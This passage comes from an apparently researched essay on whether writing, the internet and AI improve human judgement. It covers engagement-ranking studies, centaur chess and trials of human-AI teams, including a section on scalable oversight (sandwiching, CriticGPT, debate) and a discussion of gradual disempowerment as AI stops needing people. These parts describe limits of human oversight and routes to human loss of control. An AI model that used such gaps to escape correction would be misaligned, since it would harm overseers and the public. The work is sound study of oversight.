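Searching can also make people more sceptical. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated the credibility of misleading videos before and after searching for information about them, and the average rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9. But they already doubted the videos before searching, and the sample was much smaller than any in Aslett and colleagues' experiments.

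### Working together

In the 1980s, American universities began joining BITNET, an early network that carried e-mail and files. Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb (2008) compared articles in seven engineering journals before and after universities connected. Collaboration between connected universities rose by roughly 40 per cent on average. Middle-ranked universities benefited most, largely because they worked more with top-ranked ones. These figures count joint papers, a measure of scientific activity that gives little indication of whether the science got better.

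Wikipedia let strangers collaborate on a much larger scale. Its editors follow a rule called verifiability, which requires that readers be able to check a claim against a reliable published source. The rule is a proxy for truth, and it fails when the published sources are wrong. But anyone can point out a missing source, and the site keeps every earlier version of an article, so an editor can see who changed what and reverse it. In 2005 the journal Nature asked experts to compare 42 science entries in Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica. They found about four errors per entry in Wikipedia and three in Britannica, though Britannica disputed the comparison.

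In *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, Thompson and Hanley (2017) tested whether reading Wikipedia affects what scientists write. They commissioned articles on chemistry topics that Wikipedia didn't yet cover, uploaded a random half and held back the rest. The uploaded articles averaged 4,400 views a month, according to MIT CSAIL, the computer science laboratory where Thompson works. Thompson and Hanley then compared the wording of later journal articles with both sets. Papers on the uploaded topics moved closer to the Wikipedia text, and the researchers estimated that Wikipedia influenced about one word in every 300 in related papers.

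Random assignment makes this good evidence that a free encyclopedia spreads ideas among experts, but not that the experts reasoned better. A well-written article with a mistake in it could have changed the wording of later papers just as much, so the benefit depends on editors finding mistakes before readers copy them.

Online collaboration also helped psychologists correct the colour-naming result. The 2018 replication shared its materials and data online, and Hesselmann revised the materials in response to Sparrow's objections for a project with undergraduates. This let a small group with little money check a famous paper. Even so, seven years passed between the original paper and the first published failure to replicate it.

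### How engagement became the target

Search engines respond to a question, but a social media feed chooses posts for someone who hasn't asked for anything. The companies that run feeds earn most of their money from advertising, so they earn more when people stay longer. They can also easily measure clicks, comments and viewing time for billions of people, and they call these measures engagement.

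YouTube at first recommended videos largely by how many people clicked on them, which rewarded misleading titles. In 2012 it switched to how long people spent watching, and accepted an immediate fall of about 20 per cent in views. Watch time was probably a better proxy for enjoyment than clicks, but it also rewarded anything people found hard to stop watching.

A ranking system of this kind predicts how likely a user is to respond to each available post in various ways, weights and adds up these predictions, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. According to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), Twitter's system in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether the user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes.

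The weights in a ranking formula determine which posts it promotes. In 2018 Facebook announced that it would favour "meaningful social interactions" over passive viewing, and Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on the site. The Wall Street Journal later reported from internal documents that a like was worth one point, an emoji reaction five and a substantial comment 30, before adjustments for how close the people were. Before those adjustments, a post with 10 likes and 20 long, angry comments would score 610, compared with 200 for a post with 200 likes. Facebook had changed the formula to take account of whether people talked to each other, but the new version didn't distinguish conversations from quarrels.

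### What engagement ranking selects

A feed may be full of anger because the ranking system promotes angry tweets or because the user chose to follow angry people. To separate the two explanations, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's system would have shown each user. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed, mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet.

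The table shows the difference engagement ranking made, in standard deviations. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations would move someone in the middle of a group of 100 past about eight others.

| What the researchers measured | Engagement ranking compared with newest-first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
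| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the system's choices overall, but for political tweets they preferred the newest-first selection. Twitter's experiments had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. So, at least for politics, users' behaviour differed from what they said they wanted, and the system chose tweets based on their behaviour.

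The researchers then built a third feed from the tweets that each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, but largely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Wanting to hear less from opponents may be a considered preference, and a designer has to decide whether to respect it. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted tweets by favouring the less hostile ones, the feed became much less hostile without showing users more of their own side.

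The study covers only the top of the feed at one moment. Its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The third feed drew on only about twenty tweets, half of them picked for engagement, so a platform selecting from millions of posts might do better.

### Did people come to judge better?

Hunt Allcott and three other economists (2020) paid people to leave Facebook. They recruited 2,743 users and randomised the 61 per cent who were willing to give up the site for four weeks for less than $102. They paid one group to stay off Facebook until just after the 2018 US midterm elections. Its members gained about an hour a day and reported feeling slightly better. Their views on political issues became less polarised, by 0.16 standard deviations, but they knew less about the news, by 0.19 standard deviations. The trial could not show whether they became better citizens,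 because that depends on how much each change matters.

A much larger trial, with 19,857 Facebook users, found that spending six weeks off the platform before the 2020 election had almost no effect on polarisation. It found no significant effect on overall knowledge either, though users who stayed off may have known less general news and believed fewer false stories.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, also let academic researchers change people's feeds during that election. In one experiment, some of the 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users received a newest-first feed for three months. Those users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their knowledge and polarisation didn't change measurably. In another experiment, with 23,377 Facebook users, the researchers cut content from like-minded sources by about a third and found no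 effect on political attitudes.

These results count against the idea that a few months of engagement ranking makes people much more partisan, but they are weaker evidence about its effects over a decade. As Milli and colleagues point out, changing some users' feeds doesn't change what everyone else writes, and writers may have learned long before to produce whatever the ranking promotes. Meta had also introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ordinary feed in the comparison probably contained less of it than usual.

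*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022) examined 496 articles. Most of the evidence linked digital media to more political participation and somewhat greater knowledge, but also to lower trust, more polarisation and more support for populists. The 24 articles with causal evidence mostly showed the same pattern. *A Comment on "A Systematic Review of Worldwide Causal and Correlational Evidence"* (Xia, Ye and Debnath, 2025) reproduced the main findings and added 110 newer papers. The outcomes closest to judgement are knowledge and openness to other views, and according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The evidence is piling up*, it remained unclear even after this update how far digital media increase either.

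Counting findings doesn't show how large the effects are, and the quality of the studies varied. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues looked separately at outcomes such as participation, trust and knowledge. Of the findings on these outcomes that reported a direction, 76 per cent were favourable in studies that had not shared their data, compared with 58 per cent in studies that had.

Judging some of the outcomes as good or bad also depends on values. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues counted falling trust in institutions as harmful in democracies. For authoritarian countries, they left the interpretation to the reader, since losing trust in an oppressive government may be a sign of better judgement.

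On this evidence, people who use the internet can find out far more than people could before it, and communities with good rules for correction have used it to improve shared knowledge. There is no comparable evidence that individuals got better at telling true claims from false ones. Telling them apart also got harder, because publishers of false stories could use the same cheap tools. Fact-checkers often take days or weeks to respond to a story, as Aslett and colleagues note, and they never check most false stories.

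### Attempts to correct the engagement measure

Companies have corrected parts of the measure, most readily when they had little to lose. In 2017 Facebook began counting each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. The Washington Post reported that by 2019 the company's data scientists had confirmed that posts attracting angry faces were unusually likely to contain misinformation. Facebook reduced the angry face's weight in steps and set it to zero in September 2020, about three years after introducing it. Its researchers then found that users saw less misinformation and were as active as before.

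Changes that reduced engagement were harder to get approved. Facebook's researchers proposed removing a boost for posts that its system predicted people would reshare widely, and the company did so for political and health topics. According to an internal memo from April 2020, published by The Wall Street Journal, Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change to other topics if it would materially reduce the company's count of interactions. The staff had found a fault and a remedy, but whether the company extended the remedy depended on the measure they were trying to correct.

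YouTube tried adding a measure of "valued" time. It asked some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counted only the time spent on videos they gave four or five. Few people answer surveys, so the company trained a model to predict everyone else's answers, much as Christiano expected developers to do with measures that are hard to collect. It also held back some real answers to check the predictions, a small version of the safeguard Ngo had in mind. But a rating given soon after a video can't show whether the viewer will be glad, years later, to have spent so many evenings watching. Milli and colleagues found that platforms across the industry still mainly targeted engagement, because they rarely had users' stated preferences to work with.

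Governments and outside researchers have tried to give users alternatives. Since 2023, European Union law has required the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. A newest-first feed meets that requirement, but in the 2020 experiment it showed people more untrustworthy content.

Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) instead built a browser extension that used a language model to find hostile political posts on X, formerly Twitter, and move them up or down the feed. Over ten days in 2024, with 1,256 participants, this changed people's feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The researchers didn't need X's permission, so similar software could let people test a different measure even when a company doesn't want to adopt it. But users had to install the extension, and most people never change how their feed works.

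Platforms can also reverse their corrections. Meta reduced political content in its feeds from 2021, partly because users said they wanted less of it. In January 2025 it announced that it would show more again and would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, replacing it with Community Notes, which users write and rate. By then outside researchers had spent years documenting the effects of Meta's earlier ranking formulas, but Meta still decided what the next one would promote.

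## How far the historical analogies carry over to AI

People often turn the history of writing, print and the internet into an argument about AI. It has three premises:

1. Earlier tools for thinking provoked much the same fears as AI does now.
2. Those tools nevertheless strengthened human reasoning on balance.
3. AI is a tool of the same kind.

The conclusion is that AI will probably strengthen human reasoning too. That would be an absolute gain, so someone could accept the argument and still agree with Christiano that people's influence will shrink.

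### Old fears and the societies that lasted

King Thamus feared that writing would make people forgetful and falsely wise, and many teachers now say something very similar about chatbots. The similarity is not very reassuring, because the king was largely right about memory. Other old fears may look exaggerated today because people acted on them and built safeguards. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) lists institutions that people built to limit the harm from earlier inventions, such as peer review and libel law for print and deposit insurance for banking. Building these institutions took sustained effort.

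The second premise holds better for communities than for individuals. Learning to read didn't make the Vai more logical in general, and searching online made people more likely to believe false articles. But scientists and Wikipedia's editors used the same tools to correct one another. This mixed record may still be too favourable, because most of the evidence comes from societies that adopted the tools and survived.

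Historical precedents can make new tools for thinking look safer than they were, because societies that a tool ruined may not survive to be studied. If a tool helped three societies and ruined seven, later historians would find only the three it helped. Nobody knows of a society that writing destroyed, so this bias is probably small for writing itself, though it may be larger for particular uses of writing. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that practices which badly damaged a community tended to disappear when that community lost out to others. This competition limited the damage but also removed some of the evidence of it.

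It worked only because there were many separate communities, so one could fail while others carried on. Companies now release AI systems across much of the world at once, which leaves fewer untouched communities to learn from or fall back on.

People looking back on a tool's adoption also judge it by standards that the tool helped to form. A literate historian counts archives and commentary as gains from writing, but a griot who had memorised centuries of genealogy might have weighed what was lost differently.

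### The case for continuity

Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer who later invented the computer mouse, set out an optimistic programme in his 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect*. He wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person and that person's language, methods and physical tools. A change to one part could let people reorganise the rest. To show the effect of a worse tool, he tied a brick to a pencil and measured how much it slowed his writing. If every pencil had been that unwieldy, he suggested, science and commerce might have developed very differently.

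Engelbart proposed that researchers first build tools that made them better at building tools, so that each improvement would speed up the next. His definition of augmentation included a person's understanding of the problem, so a machine that produced a correct answer nobody understood would have met only part of that definition.

Farrell and colleagues argue that today's large models have more in common with a library or a market than with a mind. A library catalogue summarises books, and a market price summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know. A large model summarises a vast amount of human writing and lets people rearrange it. Someone who asks it for help with a cover letter draws on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote, and on the judgements of the people who rated the model's answers during training.

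Every such summary leaves something out. Before the financial crisis of 2008, central banks watched a few key figures and paid little attention to the housing market, where trouble was building. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) adds an example from nineteenth-century Chicago, where merchants sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers needn't inspect it. The owners of grain elevators mixed in just enough good grain to lift a poor batch into a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to organise against a system whose faults were technical. Farrell and Shalizi expect similar contests over AI. If senior officials in China use a language model to assess their juniors, the juniors can write internal documents to get a good rating from the model.

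They also argue that AI can't take over value-laden decisions simply by optimising better. During the Second World War, the US War Production Board had to weigh military needs against civilian ones, and no formula could determine the right balance. That is a good reason for people to keep making such decisions, but a weaker reason to expect that they will. An agency can still let a model set the balance, and a bad choice is harder to detect when there is no agreed way to score it.

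Other versions of the continuity view depend more on what models can't do. In *Notes on a World with Generative AI*, Askitas (2025) places language models in a long history of outsourcing that includes farming, engines and calculators, and argues that they only extend patterns in existing text. Claims about what models can't do go out of date quickly, so the history of outsourcing is the more durable part of this argument. Farrell and colleagues accept that future AI might be more like an agent, but deny that large language models are agents. Developers have since built agents on those models, so a model can be a summary of human culture and also act on its own. Farrell and Shalizi report that DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project, tried agents on open-ended government tasks, often with very bad results.

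*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI brings benefits and risks when people deploy it, so firms, regulators and users have many chances to shape the result. They think this would remain true even if AI began improving its own design, because many of the limits on what it can do lie outside the technology, but they acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong in that case. They also define human ability as mastery of tools, including AI, so an advance in AI can improve people's performance as well as the machine's.

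The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, argues more simply that slow early effects don't show that AI belongs in the same class as past technologies, since something quite new could also start slowly. This objection is sound, so the third premise needs evidence about what AI does as well as how quickly people adopt it.

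### Systems that stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that earlier tools still needed people. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody has to know which sum to do. AI systems can increasingly do both.

One argument is that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they couldn't run without them. Workers receive about 60 per cent of US national income, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials who cooperate. This dependence makes strikes and other deliberate pressure more effective, and it also shapes what firms and governments do when nobody is applying pressure. If AI replaced most human work, both kinds of influence would weaken.

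The same dependence helps people correct proxies. New York's police commanders relied on ordinary officers to doctor the crime figures, and one of those officers taped evidence of it. A department that automated its crime reports would have fewer potential witnesses, though it might leave better records for an auditor.

Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer but have less and less say in what the economy produces. They compare this with many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but little influence within the states around them. In the worse outcome, absolute disempowerment, AI activity prices people out of necessities such as land and energy.

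People might also lose skills before AI can fully replace those skills. If students expect AI to take over a profession, they have less reason to train for it, and employers have less reason to teach them. Few people would then be able to notice faults in the automated version when it arrived.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this include only feedback that makes matters worse. Real societies argue over new technology, form movements and sometimes reverse course. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect the companies that profit from AI to use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

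Much of this disagreement is about timing. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so opposition to AI is probably most effective before AI can do the opponents' jobs. Jedlička gives a reason to expect people to act early: they respond to what they believe is coming as well as to what has happened. A bank, for example, can fail because customers who expect it to fail withdraw their money. Nobody has measured whether such a reaction to AI would be large enough or aimed at the right faults.

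### Comparing the tools

Whether AI is a "tool" is partly a dispute about words. The historian Yuval Harari calls it an agent and the first technology that can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Margaryan (2025) calls this way of thinking mistaken in *AI is not an agent*. It is easier to compare particular properties of AI with those of earlier technologies.

| | Writing and print | The internet | AI |
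|---|---|---|---|
| Produces conclusions | No, readers draw them | Rarely; it mostly finds and ranks what people wrote | Yes |
| Acts alone | No | In narrow ways, such as ordering a feed | Increasingly, if people give it tools and permission |
| Adapts to its user | No, every reader gets the same text | Yes, by selecting what to show | Yes, by composing a reply for that person |
| Steered by a measure | Only through what people choose to publish | Often, by clicks and viewing time | Yes, by ratings and test scores in training |
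| Speed of spread | Centuries for writing; presses in 205 European towns within 50 years | About 15 years for the web to reach half the people in rich countries | About two months for ChatGPT to reach 100 million users |

A tool that produces conclusions can remove the need for a skill that earlier tools still required. The Third Hemisphere's *Silicon Valley’s Mythology of Human Amplification*, an essay by Tim Requarth, describes this among Inuit hunters in Igloolik, in the Canadian Arctic. Rifles and snowmobiles had changed hunting a great deal, but hunters still needed to read the land. When satellite navigation arrived in the 1990s, a traveller could cross the land knowing very little about it. During one search in a blizzard, the device directed the party straight towards dangerous ice. An elder took over and found a way using the wind and snowdrifts, which he could do only because he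 had learned to navigate without the device.

The elders had not feared every new tool, so their worry about this one deserves more weight than a general dislike of novelty. But AI doesn't always replace a skill. Asking it for a finished essay lets a student avoid the thinking, while asking it for objections to a draft does not.

The adaptation and measurement rows matter most together. A chatbot can answer questions, which Socrates complained that writing could not do, but training it on people's approval also rewards answers that they happen to like. A book may flatter its readers, but its argument is the same for all of them. Internet feeds already combined personal selection with a poor measure, and AI extends this from choosing among other people's arguments to writing new ones.

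The speed row is the most disputed. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, which makes a tool available, from diffusion, in which people learn to use it and change how they work. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months but took about another year to reach 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. In generative AI's early years, 40 per cent of American adults used it, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours, according to Narayanan's talk *AI as Normal Technology*.

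If deep use of AI spreads slowly, people have more time to build safeguards, but the long survival of payment by results in English schools suggests that they may need a lot of time. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that one earlier source of delay is gone. In the 1990s people learned to use the internet gradually, as computers and connections became cheaper, whereas a new AI feature can reach every user on the same day.

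### Human and computer chess teams

Chess is a second precedent, useful because its results are easy to measure. It shows what can happen to complementarity, meaning that a person and an AI together do better than either alone.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The next year Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult computers, and organisers later held "freestyle" tournaments that allowed any mixture of people and machines. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that two amateurs, Steven Cramton (rated 1,685) and Zackary Stephen (rated 1,398), won one of these with three computers, beating teams of strong grandmasters. In ordinary chess, a player rated 1,685 would expect to score about one point in a hundred games against a typical grandmaster, rated 2,500. Kasparov later wrote that the amateurs' skill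 in directing their computers had outweighed the grandmasters' understanding of chess. He also thought that teams of humans and computers in that period were better than the strongest machines playing alone.

The human partner's contribution was often quite narrow. According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the person usually decided which program to follow when the programs disagreed. Freestyle games left time for this, as Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* reports that each side had 60 to 90 minutes, plus 15 to 30 seconds a move.

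A hypothetical example shows why such a partnership can end. Suppose two programs disagree about ten moves in a game, and the stronger program is right about six of them. A person who chooses correctly seven times out of ten does better than someone who always follows the stronger program. If that program improves until it is right nine times out of ten, the same person makes the team worse by overruling it. This can happen even if the person's judgement is improving, as long as the program improves faster.

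No single match marks the end of the teams' advantage. Naroditsky's *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?* was about whether a grandmaster could still beat a leading program with help from a weaker one. It took for granted that even Magnus Carlsen, the world's best player, would stand no chance alone in a short match. In 2014, Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest players in the world, played four games against Stockfish, two with help from an older version of Rybka and two with a one-pawn advantage. He drew two and lost two.

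Nakamura's match did not directly test complementarity, because he had the weaker program. A grandmaster using Stockfish might still have played better than Stockfish alone. But Nakamura's position resembles that of people who use a trusted, weaker AI to supervise a stronger one, as in the oversight games that Engels and colleagues studied. In both cases, the person has to add more than the difference in strength between the two machines.

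By 2024, according to Marginal Revolution, chess programs had for years been too strong for the old human-computer partnership to make sense. Choosing between programs had become useful again, because some of the new ones worked on quite different principles, but a program now made the choice. So the teams' advantage lasted at least eight years after Deep Blue's victory and probably ended during the 2010s. People may have contributed for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use computers. Most top-level correspondence games now end in draws, which makes any remaining human contribution hard to detect.

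Chess was unusually easy for machines to take over because its rules define winning exactly and a program can play itself millions of times to find out what works. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that few real tasks are like this. They think that trained people with simple tools are already close to the best possible performance at forecasting events such as elections, which would leave AI little room to do better. Researchers can check this prediction by comparing AI forecasts with those of trained teams using simple tools.

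The rules of chess define checkmate, but somebody has to decide whether a policing policy is worth the harm it does to the people whom officers stop. People may keep a role in such questions however good AI becomes at prediction, because the answer depends partly on what they want. It is less certain that they will keep the power to act on it. Chess organisers preserved human championships by banning computers from them. They could do this because spectators want to watch people play, but a company competing on price has no such reason to keep people in charge.

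### What only direct evidence can settle

The precedents show that tools can make societies better at reasoning while weakening some unaided abilities, and that the benefits depend on practices that may take generations to develop. In chess, humans and computers working together played better than either alone for years, but eventually stopped doing so. History alone therefore doesn't justify a confident forecast, whether hopeful or gloomy.

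We can't estimate from history the two growth rates that decide whether people keep pace with AI. Adding books to a library doesn't make it produce its own arguments that take more skill to check, so the past gives little idea of how quickly AI's work becomes harder to judge as AI improves. Experimenters can measure this directly, and they can also compare a person and an AI working together with the AI working alone. That comparison was impossible for writing, because a book can't reach an answer without a reader.

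## Experiments on AI-assisted judgement where answers can be checked

In one experiment, people had to say whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People working alone were right 55 per cent of the time, an AI system alone 73 per cent, and people who saw the system's prediction before deciding 69 per cent. When the same researchers used the same set-up for identifying birds in photographs, people scored 81 per cent alone, the AI again scored 73, and the two together scored 90.

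Both results show amplification, because people did better with the AI than without it. Only the bird result shows complementarity. With the hotel reviews, using the AI alone would have been more accurate. Researchers need to test the AI alone to distinguish these two results, and many experiments don't include that test.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) suggests that the difference arises because only people who are good at a task can tell when to trust themselves over the AI. The human partner in freestyle chess faced the same problem when choosing between programs that disagreed.

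### What the pooled experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and both together. They measured the differences in Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. On average, people with AI beat people alone by 0.64, enough to move someone from the middle of a group of 100 past about 24 others. But they scored 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

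| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| People were better alone | +0.46 |
| AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19* |

*Not statistically distinguishable from no effect.

The second and third rows matter most for whether people keep pace with AI. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, those tasks move from the row where teams gain to the row where they lose, even if nobody's judgement gets worse.

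In more than 95 per cent of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task, so the poor average may partly reflect a poor way of working together. Most of the AI was also simple by present standards, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) warns that the figures may not hold for current systems.

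A newer analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled results from 420 papers, all on generative AI, and found much the same pattern. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever was better, people alone or AI alone. That shortfall looks larger than the earlier 0.23, but the margins of error overlap and the two analyses share almost no papers. It is safer to conclude only that better AI has not closed the gap.

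The newer figures also have weaknesses. Only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects came with a test of the AI alone. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of just 30 papers at each stage. The researchers found better results where people and AI divided the work, but those studies may have differed in other ways too.

### Trials in medical diagnosis

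Medicine has produced some of the most careful trials. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial from late 2023 in which 50 American physicians were given up to six difficult cases based on real patients. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in gave points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against them, and sensible next steps. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

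Nobody knows why the physicians gained so little. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not test the likely explanations, such as physicians asking the chatbot poor questions or dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. The comparison somewhat favoured GPT-4 working alone, because the researchers had refined the prompt they gave it, whereas the physicians wrote their own.

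Results were better when the task was to decide what to do for a patient. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes a trial in which 92 physicians worked through five such cases. A review, *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, reports that access to GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes per case. But the physicians with GPT-4 did not outperform GPT-4 alone.

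Researchers then tried to design a better partnership. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial of a customised GPT-4 instructed to collaborate with physicians on the diagnosis. The AI gave its opinion either before or after the physician did. Both arrangements beat conventional resources, but according to *AI Consilium* (2026), which summarises the results, collaboration again showed no clear advantage over the AI alone.

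*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) includes a trial, added in 2026, with a much newer model, GPT-5.4. The researchers gave 101 generalist physicians questions that family doctors and other generalists had sent to specialists. Each physician wrote plans for six patients, using ordinary resources for two, GPT-5.4 for two and any tool they liked for two. The researchers scored the plans against specialists' ratings of more than 4,000 possible actions, with heavier penalties for more dangerous errors.

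Assistance raised the physicians' scores modestly, but they still scored below the leading models alone. Those who used the chatbot exchanged only 1.8 messages with it on average, and they often left its good recommendations out of their plans. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the physicians had added everything GPT-5.4 recommended to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' and the model's. So the physicians knew things the model had missed, but they lost the benefit of combining the two when they chose which recommendations to keep.

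Part of the shortfall may come from the scoring. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a generalist may not have thought the answer needed to include. A plan's score is a proxy for good care, and a physician who writes a short plan for a busy colleague may define good care differently from the people who wrote the scoring rules.

Other medical studies also find that clinicians and AI working together usually do not outperform the better of the two alone. *RareLens* (2026) found that a model for rare diseases substantially improved physicians' performance, but they still did worse than the model alone. A meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies, summarised in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, found that teams beat both partners less often than researchers had expected. It also found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output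 alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other.

Physicians can also fail in the opposite way, by following bad advice. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that an assistant helped physicians correct their initial mistakes but also led some to defer to it too readily. In an older mammography experiment that Margondai and colleagues describe, radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent when they received wrong suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Physicians therefore can't fix the problem just by deciding to trust the AI more, or less.

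### Forecasting

Forecasts can also be checked, once the outcome is known. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) gave some of 991 participants one of two assistants built on GPT-4, and compared them with a group using an older model that offered no forecasts. The GPT-4 assistants improved accuracy by between 24 and 28 per cent. One was instructed to reason like a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The other was instructed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events usually happen. Both helped about equally in the main analysis, so sound advice was probably not the only reason for the gain. When the researchers left out one unusual question, the superforecasting assistant improved accuracy by 41 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for the overconfident one.

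Forecasting is another clear case where people and AI did better together than either did alone. Danny Halawi and colleagues (2024) measured forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Their AI system scored 0.179, the combined forecast of people on forecasting websites scored 0.149, and a weighted average of the two scored 0.146. The improvement over the human forecast is tiny, and people alone did better than the AI alone, as they did with the birds.

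Superforecasters may not stay ahead of AI models for long. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a continuing comparison called ForecastBench, gave superforecasters a score of 0.081 and the best AI model 0.101, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions (lower is better). It projected that models would draw level around November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor think trained people are already close to the best possible performance at such forecasts. If AI models only drew level, that would be consistent with their view, but a large AI lead would count against it.

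Weighted averages have an advantage over a physician reading a chatbot's answer because people make their forecasts without seeing the AI's. Their errors therefore stay independent of the AI's errors, and a formula sets how much each forecast counts. People who see the AI's answer first may repeat its mistakes.

### Sandwiching, and the trials of critics and debate

A diagnosis trial needs graders who know the right answer, but people who oversee very capable AI may have no such experts to consult. In 2021, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to rehearse that situation, now known as sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which the AI is better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts use the AI to reach the best answers they can without consulting the experts, who then check the answers. If the answers are reliable, the non-experts' way of using the AI might later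 work for tasks at which nobody is an expert.

Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2022. Participants chatted with an unreliable language model while answering difficult exam questions, or questions about a text too long to read in the time allowed. They did better than the model alone and better than they had done unaided. This complementarity came from conversation alone, with a model that would now look weak.

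Two experiments from 2024 tested more specialised help. In one, Nat McAleese and colleagues tested OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model trained to find faults in computer code, partly using programs into which human contractors had inserted bugs. It caught more bugs than people whom OpenAI paid to review code. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it caught alone but reported fewer that didn't exist. They helped by rejecting false alarms, but this doesn't find bugs that the model has missed.

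The other experiment tested debate. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) asked human judges questions about a story they were not allowed to read. Two copies of an AI that could read it argued for opposing answers, and software marked which of their quotations were genuine. Judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without a debate. They also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

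This was encouraging, but the debaters' main advantage over the judge was access to the story, and the judge could trust the marked quotations. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) used AI judges on a wider range of tasks, the gains shrank or vanished where the debaters had no private information. Quoting a hidden page can settle a dispute about a story, but a judge must be able to follow a long mathematical argument to settle a dispute about it.

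### Which help lets people catch the AI's mistakes

Later studies have tested more directly whether a person and an AI together are better at overseeing AI work than the AI is alone. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. People recruited through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, used the web to decide whether each sentence was accurate, and an AI rater did the same with a search engine. The AI judged 87.7 per cent of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6 per cent for the majority verdict of several people.

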